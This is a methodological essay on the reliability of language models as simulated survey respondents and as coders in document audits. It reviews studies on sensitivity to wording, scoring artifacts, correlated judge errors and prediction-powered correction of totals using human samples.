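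Predicting the effect of an experiment also differs from reacting to a change of wording. The groups in a survey experiment often receive different information or arguments, and a model may have learned which arguments people find persuasive. Questions worded with "allow" and "forbid" are about the same policy, so what people think of the policy won't show how much their answers differ between the two wordings.

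Simulated answers can change greatly with details that a survey researcher might not think to report. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) simulated answers to the European Social Survey and found that the response format determined whether a model ranked countries in the correct order or in reverse. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) compared models of several sizes with a large US election survey and found that answers changed drastically when prompts were worded differently but had exactly the same content.

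Models can also answer "don't know" too rarely. The polling company Verasight compared simulated answers with a real poll of 1,500 American adults. The best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of the people did, according to an extract in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). A three-point error hardly matters for a headline figure, but on an obscure topic, where a fifth of real respondents might choose "don't know" if offered it, simulated respondents like these would invent opinions for nearly all of that fifth.

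Researchers can still use simulations for narrower jobs. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used GPT-4.1 to predict answers to 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area. They built a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people who had taken the previous year's survey, using that person's traits and answers to 258 questions. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered the new questions, so the model couldn't have seen the results in training.

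The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, and very well by the difference between city and county residents (0.88). It was much worse at predicting which questions would get varied answers (0.31), and some averages were far off. For example, simulated residents said they went for walks a few times a week, while real ones said a few times a month. This kind of test can help a survey team decide which questions to include, but not which of two wordings to use, because Bafna and colleagues tested only one wording of each question.

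### Why matching averages is not enough

A wording effect is the difference between the results from two versions of a question, and matching people's result on one version does not show that a model matches the other. Suppose 62% of simulated respondents would not allow speeches against democracy, as in Rugg's survey. If 62% would also forbid the speeches, the simulation has missed the whole 16-point effect, and checking only the "allow" version would not reveal the error.

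Tjuatja and colleagues found that how closely a model's answers matched the distribution of American opinion did not predict how well it reproduced the effects of question wording on people's answers.

Even matching both versions may not be enough, because different processes can produce the same averages. Imagine simulated respondents who follow a crude rule on the Clinton and Gore questions. When a question comes first, they give the same answers as the real respondents. When it comes second, each of them repeats the first answer 40% of the time, and otherwise answers as if there had been no earlier question. This adapts a rule that Kang analyses, with the 40% chosen to fit the poll:

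| | Real respondents | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest, asked first | 50% | 50% |
| Gore honest, asked first | 68% | 68% |
| Clinton honest, asked second | 57% | 57% |
| Gore honest, asked second | 60% | 61% |
| Different answers about the two men | 22% | 30% |

The rule matches all four averages to within a point. It doesn't match the last row, because people's opinions of the two men were more closely linked than the rule allows. The rule would also fail on other questions, because it implies that order effects grow with the gap between the two ratings. Earlier research that Kang cites found almost no such relationship in people (a correlation of 0.04).

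Real simulations have similar faults that their averages don't show. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The simulated people's attitudes were much more tightly linked than real people's, so one opinion predicted the others too well. This is the opposite of the crude rule's error. If the simulated people's earlier answers also influence their later ones too much, their question-order effects would be too large, but Barrie and Cerina didn't test this.

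Models can also get the spread of answers wrong. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with people in an experiment on buying instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The models reproduced the average preferences under each promotion reasonably well, but not the variation in how many packets people bought. Asking the models to reason explicitly made the match worse.

A shallow method can also match people's answers well. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) had three models fill in missing answers in two surveys about vehicles, and compared them with a simple program that picked whichever answer was closest in meaning to one the person had already given. The models usually did better, but not when given only 20% of a person's answers in the survey whose data had never been public. The program relies on similarity between sentences, so its answers might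 shift when a question changes from "allow" to "forbid", but for reasons unrelated to why people's answers shift.

### The experiment still to run

No one appears to have published a study in 2026 that repeats the classic split-sample experiments with simulated respondents and compares the effects with people's. The simulated part would be easy to run because the same simulated respondent can answer both versions in separate conversations. The study should include a version with typing errors, as Tjuatja and colleagues did, to check that simulated respondents react to the meaning of a change and not to just any change.

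The old questions would make a poor test because textbooks have described the gap between "forbid" and "allow" for decades, and a model could reproduce it from memory. The researchers would do better to write new pairs of questions and register the simulated results in advance, as Bafna and colleagues did, before randomly splitting a human sample in half and asking each half one version. A simulation that predicted which wording changes would shift people's answers, in which direction and by how much, would be useful for choosing between wordings, even if its averages were several points off.

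## Testing an instrument in several wordings

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question is also a useful check on an audit. Both versions ask for the same thing about the same documents, so the auditor hopes the answers will match and can test this before relying on the totals.

### The procedure

1. Choose the main wording before seeing any results. The audit's headline figures will come from this one.
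2. Write the variants. Keep every condition and change only the phrasing. The Saudi copy question could become "Does the policy inform users that they may ask for a readable, clear copy of their personal data?" Leaving out "readable, clear" would make it a different question.
3. Ask people who didn't write the variants whether they all ask the same thing. It helps to have them apply each one to a few borderline documents.
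4. Hold everything else fixed, including the model version, the documents, the codebook, the answer options and their order, the reasoning effort and the scoring.
5. Run each wording several times, in separate conversations.
6. Compare the differences between wordings with the differences between repeats of one wording.
7. Report the result for every wording, and how many documents changed their answer.

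Paraphrases can differ in meaning even after they have been checked. Helm and Priebe had a Mistral model write and check their 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers. The paraphrases include one request for "running shoes" and several for "athletic casual shoes". A shopper could reasonably want one and not the other, so some of the variation between these paraphrases may reflect differences in meaning.

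The fourth step matters because other settings can change results as much as wording does. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 compared the same two business plans 120 times at low reasoning effort and 120 times at high. The average score it gave rose from 54.6 to 65.0 out of 100. An auditor who changed the wording and the effort together could not tell which had caused a difference in the results.

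For the sixth step, suppose that two runs of the same wording give different answers for 3% of policies, and runs of two different wordings give different answers for 10%. Chance then accounts for roughly 3 of the 10 percentage points and wording for the rest. This comparison has to use the answers for individual policies, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the pass rate.

### Six ways to ask for eight words

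In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a test suite called WISE to measure how well models obey an instruction about their own output when the instruction's wording changes. They wrote 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, and gave each a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every request three times under each of six wordings, and a program counted the words in the whole output. The main results cover 11 models and exclude two Gemini models, whose saved outputs were very short whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in collecting them.

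| Wording, for a target of eight | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |

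WISE summarises such a table with three figures:

- mean = (49.5 + 39.0 + 40.8 + 28.9 + 46.9 + 50.1) / 6 = 42.5%
- worst = 28.9%
- gap = 50.1 − 28.9 = 21.2 percentage points

A test that used only the first wording would have given 49.5%, seven points above the mean. This gap is too large to be due to chance. When the researchers ran the first wording again for a second experiment, they got 49.2%.

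The averages hide large differences between models. Across the six wordings, Claude Opus 4.8 ranged only from 78.3% to 82.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 4.7% to 54.7%.

Negative wording might seem to be the cause, but the double negative in the last row did as well as the plain instruction. Zhan and colleagues therefore gave nine of the models two more positive wordings, one that was longer and one that put the number at the end:

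| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 33.8% |

Putting the number at the end lowered compliance by 18.2 points, almost as much as the "avoid" wording did. Some of that drop may come from length, since this wording is also longer than the plain one. Compliance was still 11.5 points lower than with the other long wording.

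Opus was the steadiest model on the first six wordings, but its compliance was only 35.7% when the number came last, compared with 80.7% for the plain instruction and 83.0% for the "avoid" wording. A small gap therefore shows that a model is steady across the wordings tested, but the model may still fail on a wording that wasn't tested.

### Changes in rank, and what people understood

Wording also affected the models' ranking. The most disruptive wording in a second set was "Use no word count except eight", which models followed only 18.7% of the time. Compared with the plain instruction, Opus fell from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of model pairs changed order.

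Some of these reversals would have happened even with identical wording, because several models had nearly equal scores. In the published results for each model, 5 of 55 pairs (9%) changed order between the two runs of the plain instruction. The least disruptive wording in the second set reversed 7.4% of pairs, no more than that rerun did. The 24.1% figure is well above that level, so wording probably caused most of those reversals.

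Five people judged whether the plain instruction and the five wordings in the second set required an exact number of words. For every wording, at least 90% of their judgements were yes. All five said yes at every target length for both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than eight words", but the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower with that wording than with the plain instruction. So rewording a question can change a model's results even when a team agrees completely on what both wordings mean.

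The check covered only two of the six wordings in the first table. The five people also judged what the instructions meant but didn't have to follow them, so the experiment can't show whether people would have written answers of the right length more consistently than the models did.

### What carries over to an audit

The design of WISE suits an audit well, but its worst-score measure needs changing. The lowest score is the worst when a program can check the output, because more compliance is always better, but a higher pass rate in an audit is not better or worse in itself. The auditor should report the lowest and highest pass rates, and use "worst" only for agreement with human coders.

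These effect sizes don't apply to judging a policy, which is a different task from writing a sentence of exactly eight words. The writing task is also harder without thinking, which the researchers had turned off for GPT-5.5.

The effects varied even among instructions about output. "Avoid" wording lowered compliance from 77.4% to 44.3% when models had to use a keyword exactly once, but only from 89.4% to 80.6% when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. It raised compliance from 13.1% to 20.6% when the output had to be in JSON, a format for structured data. An auditor therefore can't use WISE to pick safe phrasings and has to test the audit's own questions.

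### One annotation question in five phrasings

Camuffo and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to auditing, because the language model had to judge a text. They gave it descriptions of two business models, A and B, and asked it to say, from an investor's viewpoint, which was more likely to succeed. They put the question in five phrasings meant to be equivalent, asked each one 20 times, and recorded the probability of the answer "A".

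Restructuring the clauses changed that probability by 8.4 to 28.1 percentage points compared with the other phrasings. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points from the original. Replacing words with synonyms changed it by 3.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

When Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, the probability of "A" ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. If they had run each phrasing only once, they could have found a 24-point difference that had nothing to do with wording. But "A" was the more likely answer every time, so a program that recorded only the more likely answer would have shown no change. Shifts in probability matter most for borderline documents. This experiment used only one pair of descriptions, so it can't show how many answers would change in an audit of many documents.

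The range of 8 to 28 points is a better guide to what rewording can do than the paper's headline claim that minor design choices can shift results by 12 to 85 points. The 85-point shift came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the startup's founder. An activist and a founder could reasonably disagree about a company's prospects, so the two prompts are different questions.

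### Comparing two conditions across several wordings

An auditor sometimes wants to know whether two versions of a question, such as the copy question with and without its qualifier, really get different answers. Market researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether simulated shoppers prefer boots to sneakers. Each version can be worded in many ways, and the difference should persist across those wordings.

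Standard tests are unreliable here, as Helm and Priebe showed with their sneaker paraphrases. The sign test counts how many simulated shoppers favour one product and assumes that they choose independently. But one paraphrase can push most of the shoppers in the same direction, so 50 shoppers who react to the same quirk of phrasing provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. Adding shoppers makes the problem worse because it makes this accidental effect look more certain.

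In May 2026, Helm and Priebe proposed a test that treats each wording as the unit of evidence. For wording number j, the researcher calculates the difference between conditions A and B, averaged over all respondents:

d(j) = average of (share of yes answers under A − share of yes answers under B)

The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all M wordings:

T = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(M)] / M

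If A and B don't really differ, each d(j) is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher therefore flips the signs of the differences at random, recalculates T, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated values that are at least as far from zero as the original T.

Suppose an auditor writes the copy question in five pairs of wordings, and the two wordings in each pair differ only in whether they include the qualifier. Removing the qualifier changes the pass rate by +6, +4, +9, −1 and +7 percentage points (invented figures), so the mean change, T, is 5. Five differences can have 32 patterns of signs, and four of those give a mean of 5 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. The average rise of five points therefore isn't enough to rule out quirks of phrasing.

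Five pairs could not have produced a significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Even if all five differences had been positive, two of the 32 possible sign patterns would have been as extreme, for a p-value of 0.063. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Helm and Priebe note that p-values are coarse with five wordings, but report significant results in up to 67% of trials with five. That is impossible with an exact count of the patterns, so those figures need checking.

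Their main practical advice is to spend a limited budget on more wordings before more repeats. With 50 simulated shoppers and Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, asking 20 wordings five times each detected a preference between boots and sneakers in every trial. Asking five wordings 20 times each produced the same number of answers but detected the preference in 49% of trials. If the figures for five wordings are too high, the case for more wordings is even stronger.

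A significant result still applies only to the model tested. Two models of the same size, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, tended to choose different products.

### Whether people are steadier

People's answers to opinion surveys also change with wording. People who label texts could be just as sensitive. If they are, some instability in a model would be no worse than what researchers already accept from them.

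Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested people and models with the same changes in instructions. Five open models rated how offensive or polite a text was, detected irony, or named an emotion. They gave 100 answers to each text under each version of the instructions. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, on a smaller set of texts. Ten people answered for each combination of text and instructions, and each person saw only one version of the instructions per task.

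| Change to the instructions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels or scale | Largest shifts | Significant shifts in both tasks |
| Labels in reverse order | Large shifts | Significant for offensiveness, but smaller than in models |
| Typing errors in the labels | Noticeable shifts | Significant for emotion, but smaller than in models |
| A request for a confidence score | Moderate shifts | Significant for offensiveness |
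| A reminder to be careful | Small shifts | Significant for emotion, and larger than in models |

Li and colleagues measured how far each change moved the answers, on a scale where 0 means no movement. The average was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for models. Chance may explain some of the higher average for people, because small groups differ more by chance and the study used groups of ten people but sets of 100 model answers. Giving the original instructions to a second group of people would show how much of the 0.33 was due to chance.

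The variation between changes is more informative. The figure for people was much the same whichever change they saw (standard deviation 0.04). It varied more for models (0.16), with some changes hardly affecting them and others affecting them a great deal. This fits the researchers' conclusion that people react to wording too, but less than models do. Li and colleagues kept this conclusion in the published version, which tested people with ten sets of instructions per task instead of five.

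People may also have seemed less sensitive to wording than they were, because each person labelled about 20 texts and some may have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task. The models were small or fairly old, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive, so the gap between people and models may be narrower with current models. All the tasks were partly subjective. A more factual task, such as checking whether a policy mentions a deadline, might produce smaller shifts in both people and models.

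Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, warn against judging models by assumptions about human behaviour that nobody has tested on people, which is a reason to run more comparisons of this kind. An auditor can do this with little effort by giving a second coder one of the variants. If the coders' answers change as much as the model's, the item needs revising whether people or models answer it.

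Coders and models should also work from the same labels. Li and colleagues found that models generally matched people better when both had the same instructions. If the coders choose between "yes", "no" and "other" while the model chooses between "met", "not met" and "partly met", some of their disagreement may come from the difference in labels.

### When the scoring causes the differences

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with known answers, using 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the answers both rigidly, by looking for an answer in an expected format or comparing the probabilities of the listed options, and flexibly, by having another model judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

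The difference was sometimes very large. On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, depending on how the instructions were worded. The standard deviation across wordings was 28 percentage points under rigid scoring, but only half a point when a model judged the answers. The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with a model as judge. Rigid scoring worked well only when its designers had prepared it carefully, as in mathematics, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions.

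Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation, but their own human check shows that some of it is real. People marked answers to 300 questions under all 12 versions of the prompt. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some versions and wrong under others. On a set of very difficult science questions, that share was 48%. A model's average accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while many individual answers change, and an audit depends on individual answers. The 12 versions changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions, so they don't test what happens when an auditor rewords a question.

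The objection applies to WISE's JSON test, which rejected any output with extra characters around the data, including the formatting marks that chatbots often put around code. Two Claude models scored zero under every wording, and at least one of their failures was a well-formed answer inside such marks. The objection applies less to the word counts, because fewer than 0.4% of outputs in the second set began with a phrase such as "Here is".

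An auditor should save each full answer and read a sample of those the scoring program couldn't classify. If one wording leads a model to write "Yes, in part" and the program accepts only "yes" or "no", the pass rate will fall although the model's judgement hasn't changed. Discarding the answers the program can't classify can also distort the comparison if some wordings produce more of them than others.

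### How many wordings to run

For tasks where the model picks one label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five paraphrases, 10 to 20 repeats of each, and preferably two models. A problem is easy to miss with only three paraphrases. Someone who picked three of the first six WISE wordings at random would have missed the worst wording half the time, and would then have found a gap of at most 11.1 points instead of 21.2.

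The smallest design they suggest is three paraphrases with ten repeats each, or 30 answers per document. Ten wordings with three repeats each also take 30 answers but cover far more phrasings, which fits Helm and Priebe's advice. Three repeats are too few to show much about a single document, but across 50 or 100 documents they give a fair estimate of how often answers change by chance. Six to ten wordings with three repeats each therefore seems a sensible start for an important item, tested on a sample of documents that people have already coded. A simple item, such as whether a heading exists, probably needs fewer.

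The variants should be phrasings that a competent author might have used, because an auditor could make any model look unstable by inventing enough strange sentences, such as "Use no word count except eight." The variants should also differ in structure. Synonyms hardly mattered in the experiment by Camuffo and colleagues, so five versions that differed only in synonyms could have given a false impression of stability.

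*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a free program that runs questionnaires on models in many versions, with an interface for people who don't write code. The program can paraphrase questions, replace words with synonyms, add typing errors, and reverse the order of questions or options. It can also ask questions separately, in one continuing conversation, or all together. The way questions are grouped should stay the same during a wording test, because it affected how closely simulated answers matched real ones.

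Kreutner and colleagues also report the share of survey answers that stayed the same after each change:

| Model | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 58% | 50% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 60% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 32% | 8% | 39% |

Synonyms changed many answers here, unlike in the experiment on business models, so an auditor shouldn't assume synonyms are harmless. The program also removes "don't know" or a middle option, which changes the possible answers rather than the wording, so people's answers should change too. An automatic paraphrase can lose a condition, so people still have to check each paraphrase.

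### What to do when the wordings disagree

The right response depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of one wording differ as much as different wordings do | Chance | Take the most common of several answers, and have a person check close splits |
| One wording stands apart | It asks something slightly different, or its construction confuses the model | Have people reread it. Correct it if the meaning differs, and otherwise keep it in the report |
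| The same few documents change under many wordings | Those documents are borderline | Have people review them, and add a rule to the codebook if one is missing |
| Many documents change | The item leaves too much open, or the model can't apply it reliably | Rewrite the item or try another model, then test again on new documents |

The third pattern can be useful. Models tend to disagree with each other on the same texts that divide human coders, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest using this disagreement to choose texts for people to review before the full run. They recommend first coding a small random sample by hand to find common problems with the codebook. An auditor could try using disagreement between wordings to choose documents in the same way, although some of those documents may confuse only the model.

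Camuffo and colleagues suggest deciding in advance to send the cases to people or redesign the task if agreement between prompts falls below a kappa of 0.4. This rule is reasonable for items with balanced answers, but kappa can mislead when most answers are the same, so the auditor should also check the share of answers that change between prompts.

Choosing the main wording in advance helps keep auditors from picking whichever one gives the most convenient total, and so does reporting every result. Camuffo and colleagues compare picking a wording this way to running many statistical tests and publishing only the one that worked. A report might state (the figures here are invented): "With the main wording, 31 of 91 policies passed. With seven other wordings, between 28 and 39 passed, and the answer for 14 policies changed at least once." The auditor can keep a conclusion that holds at both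 28 and 39, but if the conclusion depends on the exact number, the item isn't ready to use.

Taking the most common answer across wordings reduces the effect of any single phrasing, but it can't correct a problem that all the wordings share, such as a qualifier that the coders ignore and the model applies strictly.

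## Deciding which answer is right and correcting the totals

To find a flaw that all the wordings share, the auditor has to compare the model's answers with people's. But people make mistakes too, as the Saudi coders did in four answers, so a disagreement doesn't show who is right. The auditor therefore has to decide which answer to accept for a particular document, and also estimate how many documents would pass in the whole audit. The estimate needs human answers for only a random sample of the documents.

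### A blind comparison of human and model codes

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had an outside expert choose between human and model codes instead of treating the human ones as correct. Three trained coders and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform for schools. A message could receive several codes, such as "grading" and "unit planning". The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of codes both coders gave a message by the number either gave it. The human coders' agreement averaged about 0.52 with each other and 0.30 with the models, which would usually count as a poor result for the models.

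The expert, an education researcher with teaching experience, had not taken part in the coding. The researchers showed the expert two sets of codes for the same message without saying who had produced them. In the 515 human-model comparisons where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's codes 250 times (48.5%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

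The overall tie hides large differences between models:

| Model | Comparisons won against human coders |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

Only the last two results differ significantly from an even split. A study with a different mix of models could have found a clear preference for either side.

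The expert's preference also depended on the code. The next table covers cases where only one side applied a code, and gives the share in which the expert endorsed applying it:

| Code | Applied only by a person | Applied only by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered scaffolding (support adjusted to students' levels) | 86% | 27% |
| Generating summative assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
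| English language skills | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |

People did better than the models on codes that depend on a teacher's unstated purpose, but worse on several codes that they had used sparingly. The human coders agreed with each other fairly well on English language skills (0.48), but the expert thought they had all applied the code too narrowly, which their agreement could not have revealed.

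These percentages are rough. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, and the examples are among the most striking from more than 70 codes, so chance probably exaggerates some of the contrasts. Also, only one expert judged the disputes, and that expert had missed the discussions in which the coders settled borderline cases. Where the coders used a code narrowly, they may have been following a convention they had agreed on. If so, the expert may have sided with the models partly because neither had been given that convention.

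An auditor can use the same method on a smaller scale. Someone who knows the audit's purpose and written rules should judge the disagreements without seeing where each answer came from, and with the order shuffled. They should be able to answer "both defensible" or "neither", as the expert did in 54 of the 855 comparisons. "Both defensible" would suit many of the Saudi disagreements about copies of data, where the auditor has to decide what the question should measure. The judge should also review some documents on which the model and the coders agreed, because both can miss the same sentence.

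### Why agreement among models proves little

Asking several models is cheaper than hiring an expert, and their agreement is somewhat informative. In the education study, the human coders had also assigned a code 12% of the time when only one of the five models assigned it, and 63% of the time when all five did. But models can agree because they make the same mistake or interpret the question the same way.

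Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among models with agreement among people. Five models and three people per item scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores:

| Quality judged | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
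| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. The gap was much smaller for the task's requirements, which a reader can check against the answer.

Averaging more models helped, but only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of models with a single person by measuring how well each matched the average of two other people. For the task's requirements, two models were enough to beat the single person. For the other two qualities, the researchers estimate that even an unlimited panel of similar models would fall slightly short. The comparison already favours the models, since averaging reduces the noise in their scores but not in a single person's.

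Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the formula is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

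A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Consensus works better when wrong answers differ from one another, according to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which studied reasoning problems. Two models that miscalculate a sum will often get different totals, but a yes/no audit question has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

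Models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) had three models from different companies sort passages from 123 companies' privacy policies into 14 categories. The models' kappa with each other was 0.858. Brackin then tested the method on an older collection of 115 policies that law students had labelled, where its kappa with the students' majority labels was 0.629. It matched 81.3% of the labels where all three students had agreed and 57.7% where they had not.

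The drop from 0.858 to 0.629 doesn't measure only shared errors, because the two figures come from different documents. Brackin had also refined the prompt on the 123 policies, which raised the models' agreement there. The students' agreement with each other averaged 0.71 across categories, so 0.629 is not bad. Brackin reasonably treats agreement among models as evidence that other models would reproduce the classification, and uses the students' labels to judge whether it is correct.

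All three models also received the same prompt. If several models received the Saudi copy question without the coders' rule about missing formats, they might all fail the same policies for that reason.

### Keeping only unanimous answers

Another option is to ask one model several times and keep only the answers that never change. Glass and Miron (2026), in *COMPORCA*, did this with 4.2 million examples of requests and chatbot responses. A large open model, LongCat-2.0, judged five times whether each response delivered what the request asked for. People labelled 450 of the examples. The table shows what happened when Glass and Miron dropped an example as soon as one judgement differed:

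| Judgements that had to agree | Examples kept | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 388 | 87.6% |
| 3 | 345 | 89.6% |
| 4 | 318 | 91.5% |
| 5 | 300 | 92.0% |

The gain came entirely from leaving out difficult examples. When Glass and Miron kept all 450 and took the majority of the five judgements, agreement was 82.4%, slightly lower than with a single judgement.

The filter also had less effect in practice than this sample suggests. It removed a third of the sample because Glass and Miron deliberately chose 150 of the 450 examples from those with split votes. In the full collection, the votes were unanimous for 96% of examples. When the sample was weighted to match the collection, the filter raised agreement only from 95.8% to 97.2%.

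Filtering out examples with split votes can also distort a total by removing many failures from the count. People judged that the response had failed to deliver in 107 of the 150 examples with split votes (71%). They also found four failures among the 150 responses that the model had accepted in all five judgements. Four is too few for a precise estimate, but the model unanimously accepted nearly 95% of the collection. If the same failure rate held across all those responses, the missed failures would outnumber those the model flagged unanimously by more than two to one.

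A model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered very hard science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The error rate in an audit should be lower, because GPT-4.1 is an older model and audit questions are usually easier, but an auditor still shouldn't assume an answer is right because the model repeats it.

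### Correcting a total with a human sample

If the auditor only needs a total, a random sample of human answers can correct the model's count. Suppose a model marks 400 of 2,000 policies "yes" (20%). The auditor picks 200 of the 2,000 at random, and people code them without seeing the model's answers. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
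| **Humans: yes** | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| **Humans: no** | 4 | 126 | 130 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

There are 34 restrictive disagreements and 4 permissive ones. The model's share of yes answers in the sample is therefore too low by (34 − 4) / 200, or 15 percentage points. The auditor adds this to the model's share for all 2,000 policies:

corrected share = model's share + (restrictive − permissive) / sample size = 20% + 15% = 35%

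To find the margin of error, count each restrictive disagreement as +1, each permissive one as −1 and each agreement as 0. The average of these scores is 0.15, and their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

variance = 38/200 − 0.15² = 0.1675

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.1675 / 200) = 0.057, or 5.7 points

The human sample alone also gives an estimate of 35%, since people said yes to 70 of the 200. Its variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, which makes the margin 6.6 points. Adding the model's answers therefore helps about as much as having people code another 70 policies. (Both margins would be about 5% narrower after allowing for the fact that the sample covers a tenth of all the policies.)

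The model has answered for every policy, so its answers can show whether the auditor's sample is typical. Suppose the sample of 200 had happened to include 46 policies that the model passed, and people had passed 74 of the 200. People's answers alone would give an estimate of 37%. But the model passed 23% of the sample and only 20% of all the policies, so the sample probably contains too many good policies. The corrected estimate is 20% + (74 − 46) / 200 = 34%.

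This method is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. PPI combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements, and its confidence intervals are valid no matter how inaccurate the predictions are. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

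A poor model can make the estimate less precise, though. If the example had 40 restrictive and 10 permissive disagreements, the correction would still be 15 points, but the margin would be 6.6 points, no better than without the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's answers a weight:

estimate = humans' share in sample + weight × (model's share overall − model's share in sample)

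A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the model's answers out. For yes/no answers, the best weight is the humans' pass rate among policies the model passed minus their pass rate among those it failed. In the original example the best weight is 36/40 − 34/160 = 0.69, and the margin falls to 5.4 points. With the less accurate model the best weight is 0.5 and the margin is 6.0 points, so even that model helps a little.

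The same correction works for opinion surveys, but simulated respondents add less. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied it to 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census data on many more people. Statistical models trained on survey data improved the precision of estimated averages as much as enlarging the sample by 7% to 12% would, and language models helped less. In a survey, the model has to guess an opinion from traits such as age and education, whereas in an audit it can read the document that contains the answer.

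### When the correction works

The decisions of the people coding the sample determine what the corrected total measures. If they accept policies that don't mention a format, it will count those policies as passes. The auditor should therefore settle the coding rules and resolve doubtful human answers before calculating anything.

The sample also has to be random, because policies picked for looking difficult would make the model seem worse than it is. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn against reusing data the model was trained on, because the model's errors on that data will be unusually small and the interval too narrow. The same concern applies to policies that the auditor used to improve the prompt. Mozer adds that providers often update models without notice, so an auditor should run the sample and the remaining documents on the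 same version.

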